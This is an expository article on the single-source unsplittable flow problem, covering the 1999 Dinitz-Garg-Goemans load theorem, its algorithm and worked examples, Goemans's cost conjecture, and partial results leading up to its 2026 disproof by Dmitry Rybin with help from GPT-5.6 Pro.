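# The Dinitz-Garg-Goemans conjecture and its disproof by Dmitry Rybin with GPT-5.6 Pro

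## Sending goods through a network, split or whole

On 22 July 2026 the mathematician Dmitry Rybin published a seven-vertex network that disproves a routing conjecture Michel Goemans of MIT proposed in 2000. OpenAI's language model GPT-5.6 Pro found the network after four short prompts, which Ge, Xie and colleagues (2026) reprint in *Goemans's Unsplittable-Flow Conjecture*. The conjecture concerns a planner who has a good plan for splitting shipments of goods among several routes but must now send each shipment whole.

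Planners can have practical reasons not to split goods among routes. *Integer and Unsplittable Multiflows in Series-Parallel Digraphs* (Majthoub Almoghrabi, Skutella and Warode, 2024) mentions optical networks, where splitting a data stream takes specialised equipment, and freight, where splitting a load is often impractical. But a plan that allows splitting is much easier to compute than one that doesn't, so a natural procedure is to compute the split plan first and then adjust it so that each load takes a single route. The theory in this area is largely about how much this adjustment must add to the traffic on the roads and to the total cost.

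### The network and its flows

A directed graph consists of finitely many points, called vertices, and one-way connections between them, called arcs. A path is a sequence of arcs in which each arc begins where the previous one ends. All goods start at one vertex s, the source. Certain other vertices t₁, …, tₖ are the terminals. Each terminal tᵢ has a demand dᵢ, a positive number equal to the size of the single shipment it must receive. The demands need not be related to each other. Cho and Wein, in *Unsplittable Flows*, give the example of apples going to one terminal, bananas to a second and oranges to a third, all from the same depot over the same roads.

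Write fᵢ(p) for the amount of goods that a routing sends to terminal tᵢ along the path p. A *fractional flow* is any choice of nonnegative amounts that meets every demand exactly:

Σ fᵢ(p) = dᵢ for each terminal tᵢ, where the sum runs over all paths p from s to tᵢ.

An *unsplittable flow* obeys the same equations, but it must also send all of dᵢ to each terminal i along a single path. If each of k terminals has two paths, there are 2ᵏ unsplittable flows and infinitely many fractional ones. Every unsplittable flow is also a fractional flow, so allowing splits can never make the best plan worse.

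The *load* on an arc a is the total amount of goods that the routing sends over it, whoever the goods are for:

x(a) = Σ fᵢ(p), where the sum runs over all terminals tᵢ and all paths p to tᵢ that contain a.

An arc may have a capacity, which is an upper limit on its load. It may also have a cost per unit c(a), the price of moving one unit of goods over it, which is never negative here. The total cost of a routing is then

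Σ c(a) · x(a), where the sum runs over all arcs a.

For an unsplittable flow, a simpler way to get the same number is to add up the unit costs along each shipment's path, multiply by the shipment's size, and sum over the shipments.

### Why splitting makes the problem easy

A linear program is the task of minimising a linear expression subject to linear equations and inequalities. Standard algorithms solve linear programs in polynomial time, meaning that the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input size. Traub, Vargas Koch and Zenklusen (2023) note in *Single-Source Unsplittable Flows in Planar Graphs* that the fractional problem is a linear program. Its unknowns are the loads x(a). At the source, the load going out minus the load coming in must equal the sum of all demands. At a terminal, the load coming in must exceed the load going out by that terminal's demand, and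 at every other vertex the two must be equal. Capacities add one inequality per arc, and the total cost is a linear expression in the loads.

These unknowns do not record whose goods travel on which arc. Cho and Wein explain that this can be worked out afterwards by removing any goods that merely travel in a circle, breaking up the rest into paths from the source, and assigning to each terminal enough of the paths that end there. Without costs, the problem is simpler still, because it reduces to computing a largest flow between two vertices, one of the oldest solved problems in the field. The reduction adds one extra vertex to the network and an arc to it from each terminal tᵢ with capacity dᵢ. Some fractional flow within the capacities meets all the demands if and only if the largest flow from s to the extra vertex fills all the new arcs.

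When shipments must stay whole, it is hard to decide whether any routing fits within the capacities, even with only two roads. Suppose a planner must send shipments of sizes 5, 4 and 3 from s to the same place over two parallel roads, each with capacity 6. If the shipments can be split, the planner can send half of each down each road, so that both roads carry exactly 6. Whole shipments would fit only if some of the sizes added up to 6, and none do. The best whole routing puts 5 on one road and 7 on the other.

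The same construction works for any list of whole numbers. Each number becomes the size of a shipment, and each of the two roads has a capacity of half the total. An unsplittable flow within the capacities exists exactly when the list divides into two groups with equal sums. Deciding whether a list divides this way is the Partition problem, and Dinitz, Garg and Goemans (1999) point out this translation in *On the Single-Source Unsplittable Flow Problem*. Partition is NP-hard, which means that a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly. Most computer scientists believe that no such algorithm exists. A fast algorithm for unsplittable routing would also solve Partition, so unsplittable routing is at least as hard. With m roads instead of two, the problem becomes Bin Packing, the problem of fitting objects into m boxes of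 equal size.

Unequal sizes cause this. Skutella (2001), in *Approximating the single source unsplittable min-cost flow problem*, recalls a classical fact about fractional flows: if all demands and capacities are whole multiples of some number, then some cheapest fractional flow has loads that are all multiples of that number, and a polynomial-time algorithm finds it. When all shipments have the same size, such a flow breaks up into paths that carry exactly one shipment each, which gives a cheapest unsplittable flow.

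Adding costs brings in another hard problem, Knapsack, in which a hiker picks the most valuable set of items that fit in a bag. Skutella turns each item into a shipment as large as the item. Each shipment has its own direct arc, on which sending it costs as much as the item is worth, and a free path through one arc that all the shipments share. The shared arc's capacity is the size of the bag. The cheapest unsplittable flow sends the most valuable set of items that fit along the free path and the rest along their direct arcs. Rybin's network has much the same design, but with a chain of three shared arcs instead of one.

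### How much extra load whole shipments need

An exact fit is not always possible, so the theory allows some overload. Let D be the largest demand in the network, and let x(a) be the load of the starting fractional flow on arc a. An unsplittable flow is *admissible* if its load on every arc a is at most x(a) + D. To study a different allowance, we replace D with λD for some number λ ≥ 0. With λ = 0, no load may rise above its fractional value. In the example with sizes 5, 4 and 3, D is 5 and the fractional load on each road is 6, so each road may carry up to 11. The routing with loads 5 and 7 is therefore admissible.

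No allowance of λD with λ below 1 works for every network. Suppose a single shipment of size 1 goes from s to one terminal over n parallel roads, and the fractional flow sends 1/n down each. Here D = 1. Sent whole, the shipment must take one of the roads, and the load on that road rises from 1/n to 1, an increase of 1 − 1/n. With 11 roads the increase is about 0.909, which is more than 0.9D. For any λ below 1, the increase exceeds λD once n is large enough.

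Dinitz and colleagues published a version of this example in which every road has capacity 1 and no shipment is larger than 1, so each shipment would fit on any road by itself. This answers the possible objection that a road with room for only 1/n was never meant to carry a shipment of size 1. With four roads, each road out of the source must carry a shipment of 0.75 that has no other route, which leaves a quarter of the road's capacity free. A fifth shipment, of size 1, fits if the planner splits it into quarters. If it is sent whole, it raises the load on one road to 1.75, which is 0.75 too much. With q roads the excess is 1 − 1/q, the same as before.

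### The theorem about load and the conjecture about cost

Two statements with nearly the same wording stand at the centre of the subject.

*The 1999 theorem (Dinitz, Garg and Goemans):* for every fractional flow there is an admissible unsplittable flow.

Goemans's *cost conjecture*, now disproved, is that for every fractional flow and every choice of nonnegative unit costs, some admissible unsplittable flow costs no more than the fractional flow.

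The theorem was proved with a polynomial-time algorithm, and the 2026 disproof of the conjecture does not affect it. Swamy, Traub and colleagues (2025) explain its practical meaning in *Unsplittable Cost Flows from Unweighted Error-Bounded Variants*. Deciding whether an unsplittable flow fits within a network's capacities is hard, so the planner first looks for a fractional flow that does, which is easy. If there is none, there is no unsplittable flow within the capacities either. If there is one, the algorithm turns it into an unsplittable flow that exceeds each capacity by at most D.

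The conjecture contains the theorem as a special case, since every routing meets the cost condition when all costs are zero. It adds the claim that a single routing can limit both load and cost. Limiting cost alone is easy. The fractional flow spreads each shipment over one or more paths, and the cheapest of those paths costs no more per unit than their average. Sending every shipment whole along the cheapest of its paths therefore never costs more than the fractional flow. But these cheapest paths may all use the same arcs.

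In a simple example, four shipments of size 1 are each split evenly between two parallel roads, one free and one that costs 1 per unit. Each road has load 2, and the total cost is 2. Since D = 1, each road may carry up to 3 when the shipments are left whole. Sending all four down the free road costs nothing but exceeds that limit. Sending three down the free road and one down the other stays within the limit and costs 1, which is less than the split flow costs. Goemans conjectured that there is always an unsplittable flow that stays within the load limits and costs no more than the fractional flow. A single network disproves this if, for one fractional flow and one list of unit costs, every admissible unsplittable flow costs more than the fractional one. In Rybin's network, the fractional flow costs 58 and every admissible unsplittable flow costs at least 60.

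The algorithm behind the 1999 theorem could not by itself prove the conjecture, because it ignores costs. Skutella gives a network in which the fractional flow costs 2ε, where ε can be arbitrarily small, while any unsplittable flow that the algorithm finds costs at least 1. This example did not settle the conjecture, because a different method might still have found a low-cost admissible flow.

Dinitz and colleagues proved that the increase on each arc is strictly less than D, whereas later papers usually state the conjecture with "at most D". The disproof covers both versions. *A Formal Counterexample to the Cost-Preserving Single-Source Unsplittable Flow Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026) defines them separately and confirms that both are false using Isabelle, a proof assistant that checks every step of a proof.

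### Two names for one conjecture

Specialists mostly call the disproved statement Goemans' conjecture. Yefim Dinitz, Naveen Garg and Michel Goemans proved the theorem together, but the claim about cost is Goemans' alone. *Weighted Equitability and Matroid-Constrained Discrepancy* and *Independence-System Realisations in Single-Source Unsplittable Flow*, two papers from August and September, in the weeks after the disproof, both credit the bound on load to all three and the version with costs to Goemans.

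The press used a different name. Life.ru's *Математик из Нижнего Тагила опроверг с ChatGPT гипотезу 30-летней давности* (2026), a Russian report from the day after the announcement, says Rybin refuted the "Dinitz–Garg–Goemans conjecture". The Greek edition of HuffPost used the same name a day later in *Το ChatGPT κατέρριψε μαθηματική εικασία 30 ετών* (Nikitas, 2026). Both headlines give the conjecture's age as 30 years, although it was 26. Rybin himself had used the longer name in his first prompt to the model. But it differs from the theorem's name by only one word, so a reader who sees it in a headline can easily conclude that the 1999 theorem has been disproved.

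## 1996 to 1999: the problem and the theorem on load

Jon Kleinberg, then at MIT, posed the problem of sending whole shipments from one source in *Single-source unsplittable flow* (1996). He started from the older question of whether there is a path from the source to every terminal such that no two paths share an arc. By Menger's theorem, a classical result about connectivity, such paths exist exactly when every set of vertices that excludes the source has at least as many arcs entering it as terminals inside it. Kleinberg gave each terminal a demand of at most 1 and each arc a capacity of at least 1, and asked for one path per terminal such that no arc's load exceeds its capacity. When all demands and capacities equal 1, this is the older question.

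The cut condition is the counterpart of Menger's condition for demands and capacities. It requires that, for every set of vertices that excludes the source, the total demand inside the set is at most the total capacity of the arcs entering it. Dinitz and colleagues recall that a fractional flow within the capacities exists exactly when this condition holds. For whole shipments the condition is necessary but not sufficient, as the earlier example with sizes 5, 4 and 3 shows.

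Séguin-Charbonneau (2009), in *Confluent, bifurcated and unsplittable flows*, credits Cosares and Saniee with introducing unsplittable flows and Kleinberg with naming them. Kleinberg (1996), in *Approximation algorithms for disjoint paths problems*, a doctoral thesis supervised by Goemans, looked for paths without shared arcs on grids and similar networks. Several of the thesis's results use an algorithm for unsplittable flow, a hard variant of maximum flow.

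### Scheduling, and the first approximations

Kleinberg's problem also contains a scheduling problem in which several machines must finish a list of jobs by time T. Job j can run only on certain machines, and takes pⱼ hours on any of them. The network has one more layer of vertices than Partition and Bin Packing need. An arc of capacity T runs from s to each machine, and an arc of unlimited capacity runs from each machine to every job it can handle. Job j is a terminal with demand pⱼ. An unsplittable flow assigns each job to one machine, and it fits within the capacities exactly when every machine finishes by T.

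For this scheduling problem, Lenstra, Shmoys and Tardos had already shown that if the jobs can finish by time T when machines may share them, they can finish by T plus the length of the longest job when each job must run on a single machine. This is the 1999 theorem for networks with two layers. Dinitz, Garg and Goemans extended the bound to every network, using a method that does not reduce to the earlier ones even in the scheduling case.

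Since an exact answer is NP-hard to find, Kleinberg looked for routings within a constant factor of the best possible. He measured quality in several ways:

- *Congestion* is the smallest factor, at least 1, by which the planner must multiply all capacities to make the shipments fit.
- *The number of rounds* is how many separate trips the planner needs if every trip must respect the capacities.
- *The routable demand* is the largest total that a planner can deliver in one trip, with every chosen shipment whole.

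For congestion, the best earlier method was randomised rounding, which picks each path at random using the fractional flow as a guide. Its guarantee worsens with the logarithm of the network's size. Kleinberg's algorithm guarantees a congestion of at most 16 times the optimum for networks of any size, if no demand exceeds the smallest capacity. In 1997 Kolliopoulos and Stein reduced the factor to 3.23. Skutella describes the idea behind this line of work as rounding the demands so that each is a whole multiple of every smaller one, then routing the shipments from smallest to largest. Kolliopoulos and Stein also gave a version with costs that guarantees a factor of 3 for congestion but lets the cost reach twice the budget.

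### The algorithm of 1999

Dinitz, Garg and Goemans proved their theorem with an algorithm that builds each path backwards, from its terminal to the source. The algorithm starts with the loads of a fractional flow and changes them as it builds the paths.

The first step is to remove directed cycles, in which goods travel in a circle. Subtracting the smallest load on such a cycle from all its arcs empties at least one arc and does not change any delivery. No load rises, so, as Traub and colleagues point out, an instance without such cycles is no easier than the original.

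Next, the algorithm checks whether some arc into a terminal's vertex carries at least that terminal's whole demand. If an arc from v to t does, the algorithm routes the shipment along it by moving the terminal from t back to v and subtracting the demand from the arc's load. The remaining loads are a fractional flow for the terminals in their new positions, which leaves a smaller problem of the same form. The algorithm deletes an arc when its load reaches zero. Once a terminal reaches s, the arcs it moved back along, in reverse order, form the path for its shipment.

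Eventually no terminal can move this way, because each demand is larger than the load on any single arc entering its vertex. The algorithm then has to concentrate goods that arrive over several arcs, which it does in rounds. At the start of each round, it marks certain arcs as *singular*. An arc from u to v is singular if v and every vertex reachable from v each have at most one outgoing arc. After crossing a singular arc, goods can follow only one route.

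The algorithm next finds an *alternating cycle*, made of forward and backward stretches. From any vertex, it follows arcs forward until it reaches a vertex with no outgoing arcs. Goods arrive there and do not leave, so the vertex must hold a terminal. The algorithm then leaves by a different incoming arc and follows arcs backwards until it finds a vertex with a second outgoing arc, where it turns forward again. The cycle closes when the algorithm reaches a vertex for the second time. Every arc on a backward stretch is singular, because the algorithm turns forward as soon as a vertex has another outgoing arc.

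The algorithm lowers the load on the forward arcs of this cycle and raises it on the backward arcs, all by the same amount ε. This keeps the difference between incoming and outgoing goods the same at every vertex. The amount is the smaller of two numbers:

ε₁ = the smallest load x(a) on any forward arc a,

ε₂ = the smallest value of dⱼ − x(a), over all backward arcs a and all terminals tⱼ at the end of a with dⱼ > x(a).

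If ε₁ is smaller, the load on a forward arc falls to zero and the arc is removed. If ε₂ is smaller, the load on some backward arc reaches exactly the demand of a terminal at its end, and that terminal can move.

After the shift, the algorithm moves terminals back as far as two rules allow. A terminal may cross a singular arc only if the arc's load equals the terminal's demand. It may cross any other arc whose load is at least its demand. When both kinds of move are possible, the algorithm makes the move over the singular arc. Arcs keep the marks they had at the start of the round. Since each round removes at least one arc, a network with m arcs needs at most m rounds. With n vertices and k terminals, the whole computation takes time proportional to nm + km.

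### A run with three terminals

Dinitz and colleagues illustrate their algorithm on a network with vertices s, u, v and w and terminals at v and w. Adding a third terminal at u lets the example show the algorithm's opening moves as well. Let the demands at u, v and w be 3, 7 and 4, so D = 7. The fractional flow has load 11 on s→u, 3 on s→v, 6 on u→v, and 2 on each of u→w and v→w.

The arc s→u carries more than the 3 units that u needs, so the terminal at u moves straight to the source and the load on s→u falls to 8. The other terminals cannot move yet, because no arc into v carries 7 units and no arc into w carries 4.

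In the first round every arc is singular except s→u, because u has two outgoing arcs. The walk starts at u, goes forward to w and then backwards over v→w. Since v has no other outgoing arc, the walk continues backwards over s→v to the source, then goes forward over s→u and returns to u. The shift lowers the loads on u→w and s→u and raises those on v→w and s→v. It stops at 2 units, when u→w is empty and v→w carries 4, the demand at w. The terminal at w then moves back to v, and v→w disappears. The arcs into v now carry 5 and 6, enough for the terminal's demand, but the terminal must wait at v because both arcs are singular and neither carries exactly 4.

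In the second round, the remaining arcs are s→u with load 6, s→v with load 5 and u→v with load 6. The demands of 7 and 4 are both at v. A cycle from u goes forward to v, backward over s→v to the source, and forward to u. Shifting 2 units around it lowers the load on s→u and u→v to 4 and raises the load on s→v to 7. The demand of 7 then moves back to the source over s→v, and the demand of 4 moves back over u→v and then s→u.

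| Arc | Fractional load | After first shift | After second shift | Load of the unsplittable flow | Fractional load plus D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| s→u | 11 | 6 | 4 | 7 | 18 |
| s→v | 3 | 5 | 7 | 7 | 10 |
| u→v | 6 | 6 | 4 | 4 | 13 |
| u→w | 2 | 0 | – | 0 | 9 |
| v→w | 2 | 4 | – | 4 | 9 |

The shipments to u and v travel directly from the source, and the shipment to w takes the path s→u→v→w. The largest increase is 4, on s→v.

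### Why no load rises by as much as D

Let x be the load on any given arc in the fractional flow. The algorithm raises loads only on singular arcs, so this arc's load can only fall until the arc becomes singular. Each shipment that the algorithm commits to the arc before then reduces the remaining load by the shipment's size, so these shipments total at most x.

Once the arc is singular it stays singular, because the algorithm deletes arcs but never adds any. A terminal can then cross only if its demand equals the arc's load, and crossing empties the arc, which the algorithm then deletes. So at most one more shipment uses the arc, and its size is at most D. Debgupta, Morell and Skutella (2026), in *Unsplittable Transshipments*, summarise the proof this way and extend the theorem to networks with several sources. The final load is strictly less than x + D because, if a last shipment crosses,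 the arc still had some load when it became singular, so the earlier shipments had used less than x.

The argument in fact proves a little more. If we leave out one suitable shipment on an arc, the rest total less than x.

The algorithm never gets stuck. When a walk arrives at a terminal's vertex, it needs a second incoming arc to leave by. After the opening moves there always is one. In the simple case, this is because no single incoming arc carries the terminal's whole demand. The difficult case is a terminal like the one with demand 4 at v, which has an incoming arc with more than enough load but is not allowed to cross it. Such a terminal must have arrived over the only outgoing arc of its vertex. That arc was then removed, so no second terminal can arrive over it. But more goods enter the vertex than this terminal takes, and none leave, so the vertex must hold another terminal. That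 other terminal's demand exceeds the load on every incoming arc, so at least two arcs must come in.

A backward stretch also cannot run all the way to the source without reaching a vertex that has a second exit. The goods on the other incoming arc also came from s, so their path must leave the backward stretch at some vertex, which gives that vertex a second exit.

Two decades later, Morell and Skutella gave a much shorter proof in *Single source unsplittable flows with arc-wise lower and upper bounds* (2022). They start with any unsplittable flow, however overloaded, and repair it. A vertex is *open* if some path from s to it has no arc carrying more than its fractional load. Any shipment that passes through an open vertex can be rerouted along this path from s to that vertex, and each arc a on the path will still carry at most x(a) + D.

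The main step is to show that finitely many such reroutings can open any vertex. Suppose they cannot, and let X be the set of vertices they can open. Every arc out of X must then carry more than its fractional load, since otherwise the vertex at its far end could be opened too. But the unsplittable and the fractional flow deliver the same net amount to the vertices outside X, so some shipment in the unsplittable flow must leave X and come back in. Rerouting it inside X reduces the amount of goods entering X, and no later rerouting can increase that amount again. There are only finitely many unsplittable flows, so this reduction cannot continue forever, which contradicts the assumption. The planner can therefore open each terminal's vertex in turn and send its shipment there along the open path. A path that already obeys the bound still obeys it after later reroutings.

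### The guarantees that follow

The theorem also bounds congestion when no demand exceeds the smallest capacity. If a fractional flow fits within the capacities c(a), the theorem gives an unsplittable flow with loads below c(a) + D. Since D is at most c(a), every load is below 2c(a).

If no fractional flow fits, the planner first finds the smallest factor α by which to multiply the capacities so that one does. The theorem then gives loads below

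αc(a) + D ≤ (α + 1)c(a) ≤ 2αc(a).

Every unsplittable flow has congestion at least α, so this one is within a factor of 2 of the minimum. For arbitrary demands, Dinitz and colleagues get a factor of 5 by grouping shipments of similar size and keeping each group off arcs too small for it.

If a fractional flow fits within the capacities and c is the smallest capacity, two rounds are enough for the shipments of size at most c/2. The proof uses two copies of the network, one for each round, and gives every arc half its original capacity in each copy. Half of the fractional flow then fits in each copy. Applied to both copies together, the theorem gives each arc a load below half its original capacity plus c/2, which is at most its full capacity.

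The larger shipments need three copies, each with a third of the capacity. On an arc with capacity at least 3c/2, the load in each copy stays below c plus a third of the arc's capacity, which again fits. A smaller arc has capacity less than c/2 in each copy. By the stronger form of the theorem, all but one of the shipments on that arc must total less than c/2. Each shipment is larger than c/2, so the arc carries at most one, which fits by itself. In total, five rounds deliver everything.

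| Guarantee when no demand exceeds the smallest capacity | Kleinberg, 1996 | Kolliopoulos and Stein, 1997 | Dinitz and colleagues, 1999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Congestion, relative to the best | 16 | 3.23 | 2 |
| Rounds, relative to the fewest | some constant | 13 | 5 |
| Share of the largest routable demand | some constant | 0.075 | 0.226 |

The congestion guarantee has little room for improvement, because the work of Lenstra, Shmoys and Tardos on scheduling implies that no polynomial-time algorithm guarantees a factor below 3/2 unless P = NP. The other guarantees are further from the known limits. Dinitz and colleagues found a network that needs three rounds even though a fractional flow fits, and another in which a planner can deliver at most 38.45% of the total demand unsplit in one round. All these guarantees also hold for two-way roads, because the planner can replace each road with a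 pair of opposite arcs.

### Why the proof does not bound the cost

When the algorithm moves a terminal, the total cost stays the same, as long as the total includes the shipments already committed to an arc. Only the shifts around alternating cycles can change it. If a shift in one direction raises the cost by some amount per unit, the opposite shift lowers it by the same amount. A version of the algorithm that always chose the cheaper direction and still kept the load bound would prove the cost conjecture.

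This works in the second round of the run above because all three remaining arcs are singular, so the shift may go either way. If s→v is expensive, the planner can instead shift 1 unit of load from s→v to the path s→u→v. The demand of 7 then travels through u, and the demand of 4 goes over s→v and on to w. All loads are again within their limits.

For the cycle in the first round, the load bound determines the direction of the shift, whatever the prices are. Reversing the shift would raise the load on s→u, which is not singular. Several more shipments could then cross s→u, and the argument that they total at most its starting load would no longer hold.

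In the network where Skutella found the cost rising from 2ε to at least 1, this constraint is always a disadvantage for the planner. The algorithm sends off four of the six shipments at the start. The other two have only two alternating cycles, and each cycle raises the load on an arc with unit cost 1.

A smaller network shows how this happens. Two terminals, t₁ and t₂, each have demand 1. Arcs of cost 0 run from the source to p and q, from p and q to a vertex m, and from m to t₁ and t₂. Two direct arcs, p→t₁ and q→t₂, have unit cost 1. The fractional flow sends 0.01 over each direct arc and the other 0.99 of each demand through m, so it costs 0.02.

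Neither terminal can move at first. A walk that reaches t₁ from m goes backwards to p, then forward to m, closing a cycle. A walk that reaches t₁ from p goes backwards to m, forward to t₂, backwards to q and forward to m, closing the mirror image of the first cycle. Walks that reach t₂ first behave the same way with the roles exchanged. So the first shift always moves goods away from m and onto a direct arc, and it continues until that arc carries a full unit. The algorithm then commits the shipment to that arc. The final cost is at least 1, which is fifty times the cost of the fractional flow.

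Yet sending both shipments through m costs nothing and raises no load by more than 0.01. The algorithm cannot find this routing because it would have to raise the load on p→m or q→m, and neither arc is singular while m has two outgoing arcs. A planner could avoid the problem here by starting from a cheaper fractional flow, but not in Skutella's network, where only one fractional flow fits within the capacities.

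The proof by Morell and Skutella does not control cost either, because it reroutes a shipment along any path with enough room, and the only such path may be expensive.

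## 2000 to July 2026: the cost conjecture and its partial proofs

Goemans told Martin Skutella about the cost conjecture in a personal communication in January 2000. This prompted Skutella's work on whole shipments with costs. The resulting paper, which the journal received that August, lists the conjecture as an open problem in its closing remarks. Ge and colleagues note that *Single-source k-splittable min-cost flows* (Salazar and Skutella, 2009) also gives the January 2000 date. The conjecture therefore stood for about twenty-six and a half years.

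In symbols, the conjecture says that for any fractional flow with loads x(a) and any unit costs c(a) ≥ 0, there are paths P₁, …, Pₖ from s to the terminals t₁, …, tₖ such that sending each shipment whole along its path gives loads y(a) with

y(a) ≤ x(a) + D for every arc a, and

Σ c(a) · y(a) ≤ Σ c(a) · x(a), where the sums run over all arcs a.

Traub et al. and Swamy et al. state a version of the conjecture that also requires that a polynomial-time algorithm find the paths. An instance with no such paths disproves that version too.

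The paths Pᵢ need not be among those the fractional flow used, and this freedom is essential even when arcs have no costs. Cho and Wein show this with two terminals, t₁ and t₂, each with demand 1. The fractional flow sends a third of each demand along each of three separate paths, and each of its paths to t₁ shares an arc with each of its paths to t₂. It puts at most 2/3 on any arc, so an admissible unsplittable flow may put at most 5/3 on any arc and cannot send both demands through the same one. The 1999 theorem still guarantees that an admissible unsplittable flow exists, so that flow must use a *hybrid path*, which joins the start of one of the fractional flow's paths to the end of another. According to Cho and Wein, Goemans already knew of this obstacle.

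The overload can be much larger than in their example. Traub and colleagues give each terminal a demand of 2 and two planned paths carrying one unit each, and add a shared arc for every possible combination of planned paths. With ten terminals, there are 1,024 shared arcs, each with a fractional load of 10. Whichever planned paths the planner picks, all ten shipments meet on one of these arcs and put 20 units on it, exceeding its fractional load by 10 units, or 5D. A general proof of the conjecture therefore had to control the cost of paths outside the original plan.

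### The same conjecture without costs

The conjecture has an equivalent form without costs: for every fractional flow, some convex combination of admissible unsplittable flows puts no more load on any arc than the fractional flow does. A convex combination is a weighted average with nonnegative weights that sum to one.

In the earlier example, shipments of sizes 5, 4 and 3 travel on two parallel roads, and the fractional flow puts a load of 6 on each. One admissible routing puts 5 on the left road and 7 on the right, and another does the reverse. Averaging the two gives a load of 6 on each road. So whatever the roads cost, the average cost of the two routings equals the cost of the fractional flow, and at least one of them costs no more than that.

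The same averaging argument proves one direction of the equivalence in general. For the other direction, let y₁, …, y_N be the loads of all the admissible unsplittable flows. There are finitely many of them, and by the 1999 theorem there is at least one. Linear programming duality, in the form of von Neumann's minimax theorem, gives the equality

min over μ of max over a of [Σ μⱼyⱼ(a) − x(a)] = max over c of min over j of [Σ c(a)yⱼ(a) − Σ c(a)x(a)].

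μ ranges over all choices of weights, and c over all nonnegative costs that add up to 1. Dividing all costs by their sum does not change which flows are cheaper, so this restriction on c involves no loss of generality. If the cost conjecture holds for x, then for every c some yⱼ costs no more than x, so the right side is at most zero. The left side is therefore also at most zero, which means that some weighted average of admissible flows does not exceed x on any arc.

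The equality also implies that a counterexample must contain a fractional flow for which every weighted average of admissible unsplittable flows overloads some arc. Finding such a flow is enough, because the right side is then positive, and the costs that attain the maximum make every admissible unsplittable flow more expensive than the fractional one. These costs can be found with a linear program.

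Martens, Salazar and Skutella (2007), in *Convex Combinations of Single Source Unsplittable Flows*, state the equivalent form with equality, in which the fractional flow equals a convex combination of admissible unsplittable flows. The two versions agree in a network without directed cycles. The average and the fractional flow make the same deliveries, so if the average is nowhere larger, the two can differ only by goods travelling around directed cycles. A planner can always remove such cycles at the start, as in the 1999 algorithm. If the planner then draws one of the routings at random, using the weights as probabilities, the average load on every arc equals the fractional load, and no draw exceeds the fractional load on any arc by more than D.

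### Two cases that were already true

When all demands are equal, the conjecture follows from the classical fact about whole multiples that Skutella recalled. The proof shows how to make the loads whole without raising the cost. If the demands are scaled to 1, the loads entering and leaving each vertex differ by a whole number, so a vertex that touches one arc with a fractional load must touch another. The arcs with fractional loads must therefore contain a cycle if we ignore their directions. As with alternating cycles, shifting goods around this cycle in at least one direction does not raise the cost, and the planner can do this until some load on the cycle becomes whole. Repeating this makes every load whole, which gives an unsplittable flow, and no load changes by as much as 1.

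The 1999 algorithm also shifts goods around cycles, but its load bound often dictates the direction. With equal demands, both directions are safe.

The other case is the two-layer scheduling network, with arcs from the source to machines and from machines to jobs. Cho and Wein explain how a 1993 theorem of Shmoys and Tardos covers this case, including costs. A fractional schedule gives each machine shares of jobs. Shmoys and Tardos sort each machine's shares from the longest job to the shortest and pack them into bins, each with room for shares that add up to one job. If a share overflows a bin, they split it and put the remainder into the next bin. They then match every job to one bin that contains part of it, with at most one job per bin. The shares form a fractional matching between jobs and bins, and for any such matching there is a whole one that costs no more.

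The sorting limits each machine's load. The job matched to a machine's first bin takes at most D hours. A job matched to any later bin is no longer than the average job in the bin before it, so the later jobs together take no longer than the machine's fractional load. For instance, a machine that does half of each of four jobs lasting 6, 5, 4 and 3 hours has a fractional load of 9 hours. Its first bin holds the halves of the two longest jobs, and its second bin holds the other two. The matching gives it at most 6 + 4 = 10 hours of work, below the limit of 15.

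Cho and Wein tried to extend this proof to three layers. Each route then crosses two arcs on which load can build up, so each shipment needs a place in two bins at once. In this kind of matching, a solution that keeps shipments whole may cost more than a fractional one. In their example, the first terminal has a cheap route and a very expensive one, and the cheap route conflicts with all three routes of the second terminal. A fractional solution can send a third of the second terminal's shipment along each of its routes and a third of the first terminal's shipment along the cheap route. If shipments must stay whole, the first terminal's shipment has to take the expensive route. The example does not come from an actual network, so it ruled out the method but not the three-layer case of the conjecture.

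### Demands that divide one another

Skutella proved the conjecture for the case where the larger of any two demands is a whole multiple of the smaller, as with 1, 2, 4 and 12. The algorithm handles the shipments from smallest to largest.

Let δ be the smallest demand. The algorithm gives every arc a capacity equal to its current load rounded up to a multiple of δ. All remaining demands are multiples of δ, so some flow within these capacities has loads that are all multiples of δ and costs no more than the current flow. For each shipment of size δ, the algorithm takes one path from this flow, assigns the shipment to it and subtracts the shipment's load. It then repeats this with the next larger demand.

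No rounding raises the cost, and the first adds less than δ to any load. Every load is then a multiple of δ. If the next demand is δ′, rounding up to a multiple of δ′ adds at most δ′ − δ, because δ divides δ′. The increases therefore add up to less than the largest demand, D. With demands 1, 2 and 4, the three rounds add less than 1, at most 1 and at most 2, for a total of less than 4.

If the demands do not divide one another, the sum no longer telescopes. With demands 2 and 3, the first round can add almost 2. A load of 4 then rounds up to 6 in the second round, which adds another 2. The two rounds together can add almost 4, although D is 3. The demands in Rybin's counterexample, 10 and 15, have the same ratio.

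### Rounding arbitrary demands

To handle any list of demands, Skutella rounds each one down to a power of 2 times the smallest demand. Of any two rounded demands, the smaller then divides the larger, and each is more than half of its original value. The fractional flow must shrink to match. To keep the cost down, the algorithm removes each terminal's surplus from the most expensive paths that carry goods there.

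The algorithm for divisible demands then finds one path for each rounded shipment, and the planner sends the full shipment along it. The rounded shipments cost no more than the flow that remained after the removals. The surplus also costs no more than before, because it used to travel on paths at least as expensive as any that remained. Kolliopoulos and Stein had rounded demands up instead, so their cost could reach twice the budget.

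On each arc, all but the largest of the rounded shipments add up to less than x(a). At their original sizes they add up to less than 2x(a), and the largest shipment adds at most D. So for every fractional flow there is an unsplittable flow that costs no more and has loads below

2x(a) + D.

Skutella uses finer rounding to get a second bound, √2 · x(a) + (1 + 1/√2)D, which is lower on heavily loaded arcs. On an arc with a fractional load of 10D, the first bound allows 21D and the second about 15.8D, while the conjecture would have allowed 11D. In both of Skutella's bounds, the excess over the fractional load grows with that load, whereas the conjecture limited it to D on every arc.

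Because of this difference, the practical guarantees were weaker with costs than without. When no demand exceeds the smallest capacity, Skutella's algorithm keeps to a budget and stays within a factor of 3 of the smallest congestion possible for that budget. An efficient algorithm for the conjecture would have given a factor of 2, the same as without costs. If a fractional flow fits within the capacities, Skutella's algorithm can deliver everything in eight rounds without exceeding the flow's cost, while five rounds are enough when cost does not matter.

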